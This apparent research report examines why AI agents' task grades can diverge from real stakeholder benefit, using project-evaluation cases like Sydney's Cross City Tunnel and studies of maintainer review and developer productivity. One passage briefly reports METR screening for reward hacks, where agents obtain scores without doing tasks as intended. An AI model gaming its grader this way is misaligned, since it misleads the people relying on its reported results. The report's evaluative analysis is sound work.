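# Evaluating long-horizon AI agents when task completion diverges from stakeholder benefit

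## What a task grade measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database, with little human direction. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides an agent into a foundation model, which decides what to do next, and a harness, the software that carries out those decisions, manages memory and recovers from errors. Companies and researchers now give agents long-horizon tasks, which would take a skilled person hours, days or longer, such as moving a database to new software, preparing a financial model or rewriting a set of help pages. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) measures the horizon in steps, but the best-known figures on what agents can do are based on how long tasks take people.

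A task grade is the score an agent receives when it delivers its work, whether from tests, a checklist, a model or a human judge. Grades are quick to produce and let researchers compare systems, but they are assigned before anyone has used the work. An agent can therefore earn full marks for something that leaves the people who wanted it no better off. Construction firms and IT departments have faced the same problem in human projects for decades, and writers on project management have developed a vocabulary for it that applies well to agents.

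### How agent work gets its grade

The simplest grader is a program, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare systems) for command-line work. The agent works inside a container, an isolated computing environment, and test scripts then inspect the container's final state. The scripts don't check which commands the agent ran, so any route to the right final state passes. Xu and colleagues also describe a stricter design, AutomationBench, which simulates business applications, tests for changes the agent should not have made, and gives no partial credit. Such tests are clear and repeatable, but they cover only the requirements that someone thought to test.

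A slide deck has no end state that a script could usefully test. In PresentBench, agents produce a presentation from a request and background material, and a model grades it against a checklist specific to that task. Finance Agent v2 uses a jury of three frontier models to grade each agent's financial research against weighted criteria, some of them dealbreakers. Checklists and model judges overlap, since a model often applies the checklist. Xu and colleagues caution that scores from model judges depend on the criteria, the reference evidence and the choice of judge.

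Expert judgement remains the reference for open-ended professional work. The Remote Labor Index uses authentic remote jobs for which a human deliverable already exists. Trained evaluators and subject experts judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the agent's version completes the project at least as well as the human's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

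Expert review is the most probing of these methods because an expert can object to something that no checklist mentions. But the expert stands in for a client and judges the work before the client has used it. Even checks on real effects have this limit. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, counts a message as sent only when it appears in the phone's SMS database. This is a good test of sending, but it doesn't measure whether the message was useful to the recipient.

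### What the time horizon counts

The most widely quoted measure of agent ability, the time horizon, is based on grades of this sort. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs.

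METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

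where β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The growth trend is more certain than the horizon's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the variation between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon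 of 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Hours are also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The figure does not measure how long an agent can run alone; agents typically finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do. It also does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and varied on the rest. The people used for comparison resemble new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project.

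METR's established task suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, designed to be self-contained and to have success criteria that a program can evaluate. The time horizon therefore measures completion, and a model could double its horizon without people using its completed work any more often. METR warns that most jobs involve other people and measures of success that no algorithm can score. Its November update included some work of that kind, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, although newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks.

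### From input to benefit

Project evaluators often think of a chain from input to output to outcome to benefit. Williams's chapter on large public projects, *Project success*, describes how UK government departments are supposed to start from the outcomes they want and plan the outputs that should produce them. The same chain fits agent work. For example, a company might have an agent rewrite its help pages so that customers can solve more problems without contacting the support desk.

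| Link | Meaning | The help pages |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What goes into the work | The agent's running costs, staff time, the old pages |
| Output | What the agent delivers | The new pages |
| Outcome | What changes because people use the output | Customers find an answer and fix the problem themselves |
| Benefit | An outcome that a named stakeholder values, measured against a baseline | The support desk handles fewer requests than before the rewrite |

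A stakeholder is anyone who pays for, uses, maintains or is affected by the work, and a baseline is the value of the measure before the work began. The task grade belongs in the output row. A checklist can confirm that each new page is accurate, readable and free of dead links, but not whether a customer with a broken router opens it, because the grading happens before any customer can.

The vocabulary of AI research can hide this. Xu and colleagues use "work outcome" for the answers, files and changed records that an agent produces, all of which are outputs on the chain above. When researchers call an agent evaluation outcome-based, they usually mean that the grader looked at the final product and not only at the steps. A project manager would take the phrase to mean that somebody checked the effects later.

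A few benchmarks use simulation to measure results further along the chain. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent runs an online business and is scored on total assets at the end of the year. That is closer to what an owner cares about, but the score is only as reliable as the simulated market. In real use, every step after the output depends on people the agent does not control. Williams gives the example of a new road, which leads to local development only if the local authority or businesses take up the opportunity.

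### Three failures behind a good grade

The grade may be wrong about the output. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub and runs tests on their fixes. According to Chen and colleagues, a substantial share of the successes that developers have reported on it reflect weak tests or leaked training data rather than genuine repairs. METR screens its own runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent obtains the score without doing the task as intended, and has several people review the suspicious ones. In all these cases, a more careful inspection on the same day could show that the work is worse than its score.

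A sound output can also go unused. Oguz, in *Project Success*, a chapter of a project-management textbook, tells a teaching story about a grocery chain that installs self-checkout tills in fifty stores. The project is on time and within budget, and an inspection committee visits every store, checks the tills against the requirements and accepts them. Shoppers then avoid the new areas and wait more than ten minutes for a cashier. The chain finds that the main reason is the lack of human contact. Many customers, especially older ones, want to ask about a warranty or have a short chat. The tills work properly, so a second inspection would pass them again. After the chain adds staff to the self-checkout areas, more customers use them.

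Use does not guarantee benefit either. Suppose the shoppers had started using the tills at once, but the queues had just moved from the cashiers to the machines. Or suppose the agent that rewrites the help pages leaves out the support desk's telephone number. Customers read the pages, calls fall, and the company saves money. Page views stay high even though customers whose problem the pages do not cover give up. The same work benefits the company and causes these customers a disbenefit, meaning an outcome that a stakeholder counts as a loss.

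Better tests and stricter judges help only where the grade was wrong. An infallible grader would have passed the tills, because they met their specification. The chain has to watch its shops to learn whether anyone uses the tills, and measure what shoppers or the company gained to learn whether that use helps anyone. Lyytinen and Hirschheim made similar distinctions for information systems in 1987. *Defining project success* (Bannerman, 2008) summarises their scheme, in which a system may overrun its time and cost limits, fail to match its goals, or go unused. They argued that all of these are forms of one failure, a system's inability to meet the expectations of a specific group of stakeholders. Their definition is useful because it also covers the telephone number example, where the same delivery succeeds for the company and fails for some of its customers.

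### Two kinds of project success

The classic test of a project is whether the team finished on time, within budget and to specification, three criteria that project managers call the iron triangle. De Wit argued in a 1988 paper that this tests *project management success*. De Wit distinguished it from *project success*, the degree to which the project meets its objectives and benefits the organisation that invested in it. The grocery chain had project management success on the day its committee signed off.

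Later writers have mostly subdivided the second idea. Pinto and Slevin, also in 1988, added the client's side, which covers whether the intended users adopt the result, are satisfied with it and work better because of it. Bannerman arranges the criteria in five ascending levels: the quality of the working process, project management, the product, the business, and strategic success as recognised by outsiders such as competitors or the public. Zwikael and Meredith (2020), as reported by Williams, divide success by who is accountable for it. The project manager is accountable for the plan and the project owner for the business case, while the funder looks at the return on the investment.

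A task grade can fairly measure how well an agent followed its instructions and still be a poor guide to whether the company should have given it that job, or should give it the next one. Separating these questions helps answer the objection that it is unfair to mark an agent down because shoppers like cashiers. The objection is right about grading the agent, and a developer comparing how well two models write code has good reason to leave shoppers out of it.

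A project can also miss its targets and still benefit the people it was meant to serve. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late and, by Bannerman's account, cost nearly fifteen times its budget, with a small opera stage and a badly placed orchestra pit. Yet it has served audiences for decades and is a World Heritage Site. Bannerman concludes that project management success is neither necessary nor sufficient for project success. Similarly, an agent's software fix that fails one test out of forty scores zero under an all-or-nothing rule, but it may still save the maintainer most of a day.

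### Why the delay matters

Bannerman observes that a project's success can be judged when it closes if the project is an end in itself, but only later if it is a means to something else. Much of the long work that people would like to give to agents is a means to something else. On the day of a database migration, tests can confirm that every record arrived intact. But the company migrated to pay less for hosting or to make later changes easier, and it learns whether it succeeded from the next year's bills and how easy that year's changes are to make. The value of a research result becomes clear when other people build on it or fail to reproduce it. Early measurements of a redesign can even be misleading, because regular users are often slower at first while they relearn where things are.

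Xu and colleagues make a related distinction between work that is finished once the agent delivers it and work that stays open while other people assess it, approve it or return to it after later events. A software repair counts as finished at delivery in SWE-bench, but the maintainers who have to work with it afterwards may not consider it finished.

A single verdict at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues found this pattern across the research they surveyed, where researchers have responded by scoring an agent's individual steps as well as its final result. Step-by-step scoring can show where a long run went wrong, but it still covers only events before delivery, so it would not have helped the grocery chain.

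Waiting longer also allows more outside events to affect the result, as Bannerman warns. If support requests fall in the quarter after the new help pages go live, the cause could be the pages, a quiet season or a fix to the product.

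## Projects that met their plan and produced little benefit

The grocery chain with the unpopular tills comes from a textbook, but Sydney's Cross City Tunnel is a real project that went wrong in much the same way. It opened on time and worked, but most of the expected drivers didn't use it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from evaluations of public projects in Norway and England. It is less discouraging than the most quoted statistic, that only one large project in 200 delivers everything it promised.

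### The Cross City Tunnel

The New South Wales government wanted the Cross City Tunnel, which runs for 2.1 kilometres under central Sydney, to clear traffic from the streets above. The 1999 design was meant to take 51,000 cars a day off those streets and leave more room for buses, cyclists and pedestrians. A private consortium, CrossCity Motorway, agreed to build the tunnel, run it for about 30 years and recover its money from tolls. The Audit Office of New South Wales examined the project nine months after the tunnel opened in August 2005. *The Cross City Tunnel Project* (2006) records that the consortium delivered on time.

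The state's roads authority also kept its promise of a tunnel at "no net cost to government", but drivers were to pay for an overrun. The project needed A$110 million of extra work after the bidding, and the authority funded it by letting the consortium charge higher tolls. The auditors calculated that by 2018 the toll would be about 35% higher than first planned.

The consortium forecast that 87,088 vehicles a day would use the tunnel by June 2006, rising to almost 100,000 by 2016. The table's actual figures up to 2006 are the auditors' estimates. The 2009 figure comes from InvestSMART's *No light at the end of Sydney's city tunnel* (2013), and the last figure comes from Transurban (2013), the toll-road company that later bought the tunnel.

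| Period | Forecast, vehicles a day | Actual, vehicles a day |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks, full toll of A$3.56 | about 70,000 | under 20,000 |
| Toll-free period, late 2005 | over 70,000 | about 50,000 |
| Average at full toll, to early 2006 | over 70,000 | under 25,000 |
| Half toll, from March 2006 | 87,088 by June | about 34,000 |
| 2009 | about 90,000 | 35,400 |
| First half of 2013 | over 90,000 | 35,846 |

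Four years after the tunnel opened, traffic was still at about 40% of the forecast, and it had hardly changed four years after that. Early on, a witness on the consortium's side had reasonably told an inquiry by the NSW Parliament that it was too soon to judge, because toll roads normally take at least two years to reach their forecast traffic. The auditors accepted that new roads go through such a period, but they correctly doubted that it explained the shortfall, since traffic had stayed well below forecast even when the tunnel was free.

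The tolls could not support the debt. Tunnels and Tunnelling reported that lenders called in a receiver in 2006 on behalf of 16 banks, which the project owed US$439 million. New owners bought the tunnel in 2007, but it went into receivership again in September 2013, after more weak traffic and a dispute over a A$60 million tax bill. Transurban then bought the senior debt for A$475 million and, according to SBS's *Transurban buys Sydney tunnel for $475m* (2014), took over the tunnel the following year. The original owners had reportedly spent A$1 billion to finance and build it.

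The losses and gains fell on different people. The original shareholders, who included public-service pension funds, lost control of the tunnel within a year and a half. Drivers on the surface faced dozens of lane and junction changes, made because planners had expected more than 80,000 vehicles a day to move underground. The auditors described the result as "slow, tangled traffic". At full toll, the tunnel cannot have taken even half of the planned 51,000 cars off the surface roads. Drivers who did use it presumably thought the trip was worth the toll.

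The tunnel ruined its first owners, but Transurban paid less than half as much for it and has done well. Transurban's *Asset & debt overview* gives toll revenue of A$82 million for the 2026 financial year and earnings of A$55 million before interest, tax and depreciation, about 12% of the purchase price. The state protected its budget but has had to revisit tolls. Transurban's *NSW Toll Reform and June traffic* (2026) announces a 20% toll cut at the tunnel, expected in 2028, within a wider package of payments between the government and road owners that is meant to leave the owners no worse off.

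Turner and Zolin (2012), in *Forecasting success on large projects*, observe that stakeholders judge a large project by different objectives and can change their minds for years after it opens. Turner and Zolin therefore look for early signs of those later judgements. The tunnel would need at least four separate assessments, and the assessment of how it served its owners would depend on the year it was made.

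The state's method of choosing a builder made an inflated forecast likely. Bidders competed mainly on how much they would pay the roads authority upfront, and a bidder that expected more traffic could afford to offer more. CrossCity offered A$100.1 million. For the standard design, one rival wanted the state to pay it A$42 million and the other wanted A$119.3 million. CrossCity's traffic forecast for that design was 12% higher than one rival's and 50% higher than the other's. When the highest estimate of an uncertain quantity wins, the winner has usually overestimated, which economists call the winner's curse. The auditors concluded that the gap should have prompted much closer scrutiny.

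The auction explains only part of the error. Even the most cautious bidder expected about two-thirds as much traffic as the winner did, and actual traffic was less than a third of the winner's forecast. The tunnel was not unusual, either. Grad and Kenyon report that most of the private toll highways built in Australia over a 15-year period went into receivership or administration soon after opening, although respected consultancies had supplied the traffic forecasts.

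### The Opera House and a failed accounting system

Unlike the tunnel, the Sydney Opera House did not meet its plan. It opened in 1973 after the delay and overspending that Bannerman describes, and it was a scaled-down version of the design, according to Macquarie University's *Budget blowouts and broken promises*. Alexander Budzier, who studies large projects at Oxford, uses it as the standard example of a badly run project that turned out well. Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), an account of an interview with Budzier, credits the building with helping to redefine Sydney and with lasting economic value.

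A reviewer who assessed the projects on opening day would have misjudged both. The Opera House is weaker evidence, though, because we can't compare Sydney with a Sydney that never built it, while the tunnel's traffic could be checked against a daily forecast. The Opera House, now a World Heritage Site, is also famous because it is exceptional. Late, expensive buildings that never became useful are less well known, so they are seldom cited in this argument.

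In a conversation with Peter, Bent Flyvbjerg, a leading researcher on large projects, argues that the Sydney Opera House destroyed the career of its architect, Jørn Utzon, and that the building did not justify this harm. He points out that few people can name another Utzon building. There are a few small ones in Denmark and an assembly building in Kuwait. If Flyvbjerg is right, the harm includes the loss of other buildings Utzon would have designed.

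Budzier's other example is closer to the work companies give to agents. A German supermarket group spent half a billion euros on an accounting system, which went live on time and won industry awards. Fifteen months later, a new chief executive cancelled it and wrote off the whole investment because the system did not fit the business.

### Twenty Norwegian projects

People remember cases like these because the results were extreme, but Norway has more systematic evidence. Since 2000 its Ministry of Finance has required outside reviewers to check the plans of large state projects, which in 2018 meant those expected to cost more than 750 million kroner. *Ex post Evaluation of Large Public Projects* (Volden, 2018) combined the evaluations of 20 of these projects. By then 252 projects had entered the scheme, 92 were complete, and 40 had been in use for more than five years, long enough to judge.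 The 20 were half of that last group and included eight roads, five building projects, three railways, two defence projects and two IT systems.

Evaluators scored each project on six criteria, with 6 as the top mark. Five come from the evaluation of development aid, and the programme added the sixth, benefit-cost efficiency. The definitions below follow *Norwegian perspectives on ex post evaluation* (Welde and Volden, 2021), which groups the criteria into three levels of success.

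| Level | Criterion | What the evaluators ask | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Efficiency | Did the project keep to cost, time and quality, and use its resources economically? | 4.7 |
| Tactical | Effectiveness | Did the agreed outcome occur, and did the project contribute to it? | 4.7 |
| Strategic | Other impacts | What else did the project cause, good or bad, and for whom? | 4.4 |
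| Strategic | Relevance | Does it meet a need, given national priorities and stakeholders' preferences? | 4.6 |
| Strategic | Sustainability | Are the benefits likely to last for the project's lifetime? | 4.6 |
| Strategic | Benefit-cost efficiency | How does the value that people place on its effects compare with the cost? | 4.2 |

On these averages, most of the projects did well, and they were only slightly better at delivery than at producing benefits. The journal version of the study, *Public project success as seen in a broad perspective* (2018), suggests that the outside checks may explain the good results. If so, public projects without such checks may do worse. These checks covered cost estimates and contracts. A second check, on whether the state had picked the right kind of project, began only in 2006, and none of the 20 projects had been through it.

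The gap appears when the projects are separated by sector. Building projects were the best at delivery, scoring 5.4 for efficiency, but they scored 4.2 for effectiveness and 3.8 for benefit against cost. Volden notes that they had produced limited outcomes several years after completion, and that some had goals that a building alone could not achieve. Road projects had some of the largest cost overruns and scored 4.4 for efficiency, but they scored 5.3 on both of the other measures. Railway projects scored 4.3 for efficiency, 3.3 for effectiveness and 2.7 for benefit against cost.

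Some of this difference comes from the projects' goals. Volden suggests that roads may have done well partly because their goals were trivial, since a road meant to shorten a journey does so on the day it opens. The railways had the harder goal of moving travellers out of their cars. Effectiveness scores favour projects with modest goals, which makes it risky to compare projects whose goals differ. In several cases the evaluators had to reconstruct the goals before they could score anything. Volden also warns that some scores may be too generous, because evaluators hesitated to criticise without hard evidence but were willing to mention benefits they were unsure of.

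Welde and Volden reported three years later, when the programme had evaluated 34 projects. They published separate scores for 16 transport projects, which makes it possible to check whether success at one level went with success at another. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and a correlation near 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relationship. Operational success has a correlation of 0.06 with tactical success, 0.07 with value for money and 0.22 with strategic success. The correlation between tactical success and value for money is 0.74.

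In this group, an evaluator could have inferred almost nothing about a project's usefulness from how well it was run. The railway from Sandvika to Asker scored 5 for delivery and 2 for usefulness to travellers. The Atlantic Ocean Tunnel, a road project, scored 3 for delivery, 5 for usefulness and 6 for value for money. But there are only sixteen projects, and nine of them have the same operational score of 4, so a real but modest link could easily go undetected.

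Norway controls project costs well. Across 58 transport projects, the median final cost was about 1% above the estimate that had a 50% chance of being exceeded. Benefits have still remained uneven, partly because, according to Welde and Volden, value for money has had little or no influence on which projects the state selects.

### Where the 0.5% figure comes from

*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects, which Gardner says range from technology to the Olympic Games, highways and hydroelectric dams (Mind Tools, *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner*, 2023). According to the book's figures, as repeated in Scordo's *How to Connect Project Success to Business Outcomes* (2026), 47.9% of the projects came in on budget, 8.5% came in on budget and on time, and 0.5% met both targets and also delivered the promised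 benefits. Budzier now gives the same 0.5% for more than 22,000 projects.

Most projects missed their budget or schedule, regardless of their benefits. The ratio of the last two figures is more relevant because it covers only projects that met both. About 6% of these, or one in 17, also delivered the promised benefits. Taken at face value, this means that most well-run projects fall short of their promised benefits, as the tunnel did.

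One good reason not to take it at face value is that "benefit" means traffic in the published studies of transport projects from this database. The researchers compare the number of vehicles or passengers in the first year of operation with the forecast at the time of the decision. That is a fair test of the Cross City Tunnel, whose traffic never recovered, but not of projects whose use builds up slowly. It also leaves out the value of each trip.

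The count also grades each project as pass or fail against what was promised. A project that was expected to return three times its cost and returns two and a half times fails, even though it is still an excellent investment. The Opera House is among the 99.5% of projects that fail.

The 0.5% figure also depends on how the count treats projects with missing data, since confirming that a project met all three targets requires data on all three. Conversable Economist's *infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) summarises an analysis by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester of an earlier and smaller part of the data, with projects from 1927 to 2013. On average, costs overran and benefits fell short in every category of project, but not all of the underlying studies had figures for both expected and actual costs and benefits.

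Outsiders can't check the figure because the database is closed. Chapman (2024) makes this the main complaint in *Project delivery performance* and argues that repeating claims from unverified data doesn't make them secure. Chapman also quotes Flyvbjerg and colleagues' admission that the projects for which data exist may not represent the rest. Budzier runs a firm that advises on major projects, which is another reason to want the data made public, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

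Chapman's alternative uses public records of all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The agency compared the benefits of 131 of them with the forecast, one or five years after opening. Benefits fell short of the forecast in 67% of schemes, and the median scheme returned 2.9 times its cost, compared with a median forecast of 4.3 times. Yet 93% of the schemes returned at least what they cost.

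Chapman's figures also warrant some caution, because the agency evaluated its own schemes and its estimate of lifetime benefits, made a few years after opening, is still largely a forecast. Roads are also the sector where Norway found benefits easiest to obtain.

The English data support the Norwegian finding that good delivery is a poor guide to benefit. About one in eight of the schemes that kept to their budget returned less than they cost, compared with about one in thirty of those that overspent. The agency also got better at controlling costs, with the median scheme going from 11% over budget in the years to 2008 to 6% under budget afterwards. Over the same periods, the share of schemes that failed to repay their cost rose from four in 94 to five in 37. There is no sign that controlling costs protected value, but with only nine schemes that failed to repay their cost and a financial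 crisis in the middle of the period, the data are too limited to conclude that it reduced value.

Projects commonly deliver fewer benefits than promised, but projects that are not worth their cost seem to be much rarer, at least among roads. Companies' own reports are consistent with this. Scordo cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Wellingtone in which 52% of organisations claim a record of success, but only 42% say that they mostly or always deliver the full benefits of their projects. At least some organisations must be counting projects as successes even when they don't deliver the full benefits.

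### Why the benefit goes missing

The evidence is strongest for inflated forecasts, and it comes from Sydney, the other Australian toll roads and two-thirds of the English schemes. Some of the causes also apply to AI agents. A company that lists twenty jobs for an agent, estimates the savings from each and funds the top three will tend to pick jobs whose savings it has overestimated. A vendor that sells agents on promised savings has much the same incentive to inflate its forecasts as a bidder for a toll road. Unlike a tunnel, though, agent work can be tried on a small scale first. For example, a company can have an agent rewrite ten help pages before it commissions three hundred.

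Sometimes the project delivers the wrong thing. The supermarket's accounting system is the clearest case, and the Norwegian buildings with goals that a building could not achieve are a milder one. Budzier finds that projects which met all three targets spent 20% to 30% of their cost on planning, while most projects spend 3% to 5%. This association doesn't show that planning caused the success, since well-understood projects may be easier both to plan and to finish. Agents can just as easily deliver the wrong thing. If customers keep calling because the router is faulty, an agent told to rewrite the help pages can do so perfectly without reducing the calls. This mistake costs less than a tunnel, and the company can throw the pages away. But it may also be easier to make, because people think less before starting cheap work.

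A sound project can also lack users. In Sydney the toll kept drivers out of the tunnel, and the auditors thought that resentment over the road changes could reduce traffic further. The Norwegian railways needed new trains, timetables, parking and land-use policies before travellers would switch, and a railway builder controls few of these. An agent's work also depends on changes elsewhere, though on a smaller scale. Customers reach help pages through a search engine or a link in the product, and if those still lead to the old pages, customers won't read the new ones.

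Changed conditions matter most when work takes years. Norwegian road projects spend an average of 8 to 12 years in planning and appraisal. The Cross City Tunnel took seven years from its first published design to its opening, during which its length roughly doubled and its estimated cost rose from A$273 million to A$680 million. An agent that finishes in a week largely avoids such changes before delivery, but its speed gives no protection afterward. The supermarket's system had been running for over a year when the new chief executive arrived, and a new version of the product can make the help pages obsolete within a month.

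The last cause is that nobody is responsible for the benefit once the work is handed over. Williams observes that attention to a public project's strategic aims often fades as soon as the project is funded, and that in many countries a separate body carries out the work. In Sydney, the panels that had assessed the bids no longer existed when the roads authority agreed to the second toll increase. Scordo describes the same problem inside companies, where the benefit arrives months after the team has split up, and nobody is responsible for it by then if only the project manager was.

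This cause can also affect projects outside construction, and agents probably make it worse. Six months after a project run by people ends, a company can usually still find the manager and ask what went wrong. An agent's run ends when it delivers the pages, so unless someone on the staff has agreed to track how many calls the support desk gets, nobody will notice that the number never fell.

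## Agent work that passed its checks but was rejected or little used

AI agents are too new for anyone to have followed their work for five years, as evaluators did with Norway's roads and railways. Researchers have instead compared nearby stages of the work: passing tests and winning a maintainer's approval, writing code and releasing software, and proposing a research idea and trying it out. The gain is usually smaller at the later stage, although one software company doubled its output with no visible rise in rejected work. None of these studies directly measured whether end users were better off.

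### From passing tests to a maintainer's approval

On an open-source project, contributors propose changes as pull requests, and a maintainer either merges each one into the shared code or asks for something better. SWE-bench instead judges changes by running the project's tests. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of the two standards.

METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). All three projects feature in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had screened for tests that would reject valid fixes. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests. METR included those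 31 to see whether the tests also reject good work, and found that they did on only one of 27 issues.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's fixes on 34% of issues, the model scores 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because the human fixes pass the tests every time. The maintainers rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of their rejections were close calls.

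After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%. The adjustment divides the 23% by 0.68, which gives 34%, or 24 points below 58%. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests. On these averages, the share is about 60% before the adjustment and 40% after it.

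The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes, and METR's error bars don't account for that. The result is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 81%, which would still leave a gap of 16 to 30 points.

The maintainers rejected passing fixes for several kinds of reason. Some fixes didn't solve the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed a fault. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. More thorough tests would catch the faults but would do little about working code that is unpleasant to maintain. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers more often found that its passing fixes left the issue unsolved. Claude Opus 4 won few extra approvals, although many of its failures were now only matters of code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, where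 GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor revises after reading the maintainer's comments, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally run. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would usually require, and this may have made the gap smaller. The tasks were also small, with the average human fix changing about 17 lines, so it is hard to know how large the gap would be on a task that takes a week.

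The models are also more than a year old. METR found some sign that approval was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The study therefore gives no good basis for guessing whether the gap has since narrowed. Nobody used the fixes either, since the maintainers were making hypothetical decisions on a private copy of the code.

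### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that engineers at a mid-sized software company with heavy AI use were rejecting more changes, or merging them and then undoing them. If maintainers' objections carried over to ordinary commercial work, such a company should see one or the other. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

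The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Not all of the increase is due to the tools. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same month, and made a more cautious estimate that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that could be due to chance.

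The developers don't seem to have split their work into more pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and they produced about twice as many new features. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Colleagues also continued to merge most pull requests, though the share fell from 91% to 85%. They merged AI-written ones as often as others of similar size by the same author. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results come from real work rather than a benchmark, and are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse.

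Several differences between the studies could reconcile this with METR's result. The company's developers could correct the AI's work before and during review, while METR's agents had a single try. The developers also had newer models for part of the period. The age of the code may matter too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the company's newer repositories (where each project's code is stored). In those created before 2022, the increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance. The projects in METR's study are long-established.

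The stable merge rate is also less reassuring because people at the company reviewed a smaller share of the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

The revert rate has limits as well. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests rose faster, so the share reverted looks flat or better. Engineers revert a change when they notice it causing trouble, so a feature that nobody uses is unlikely to be reverted. Slower problems, such as code becoming harder to change, appear only when someone follows the code for longer after merging. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks "do not show the value of the added code". They had no data on the company's customers,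 and they regard the company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, as close to a best case.

### From more code to more releases

A developer writes lines of code in files, saves related changes together as a commit, and bundles commits into a pull request for a particular repository. Customers receive the software only later, as a release, which is a numbered version packaged for use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much AI tools increased output at each of these stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

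The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Some agents from 2025 work alongside a developer who supervises them, and others take a task and return a finished pull request.

The design is a matched event study. For each developer who adopted a tool, the researchers found another who had opened a pull request exactly one year earlier and had been similarly active in the 12 weeks before it. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. Matching on activity matters because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, so comparing them with idle developers would make the busy spell look like an effect of the tool. The researchers then measured each developer's output as a percentage of that person's average before adoption, and took the difference between the adopter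 and the match. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Effects added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
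| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not applicable | 1.3 times |

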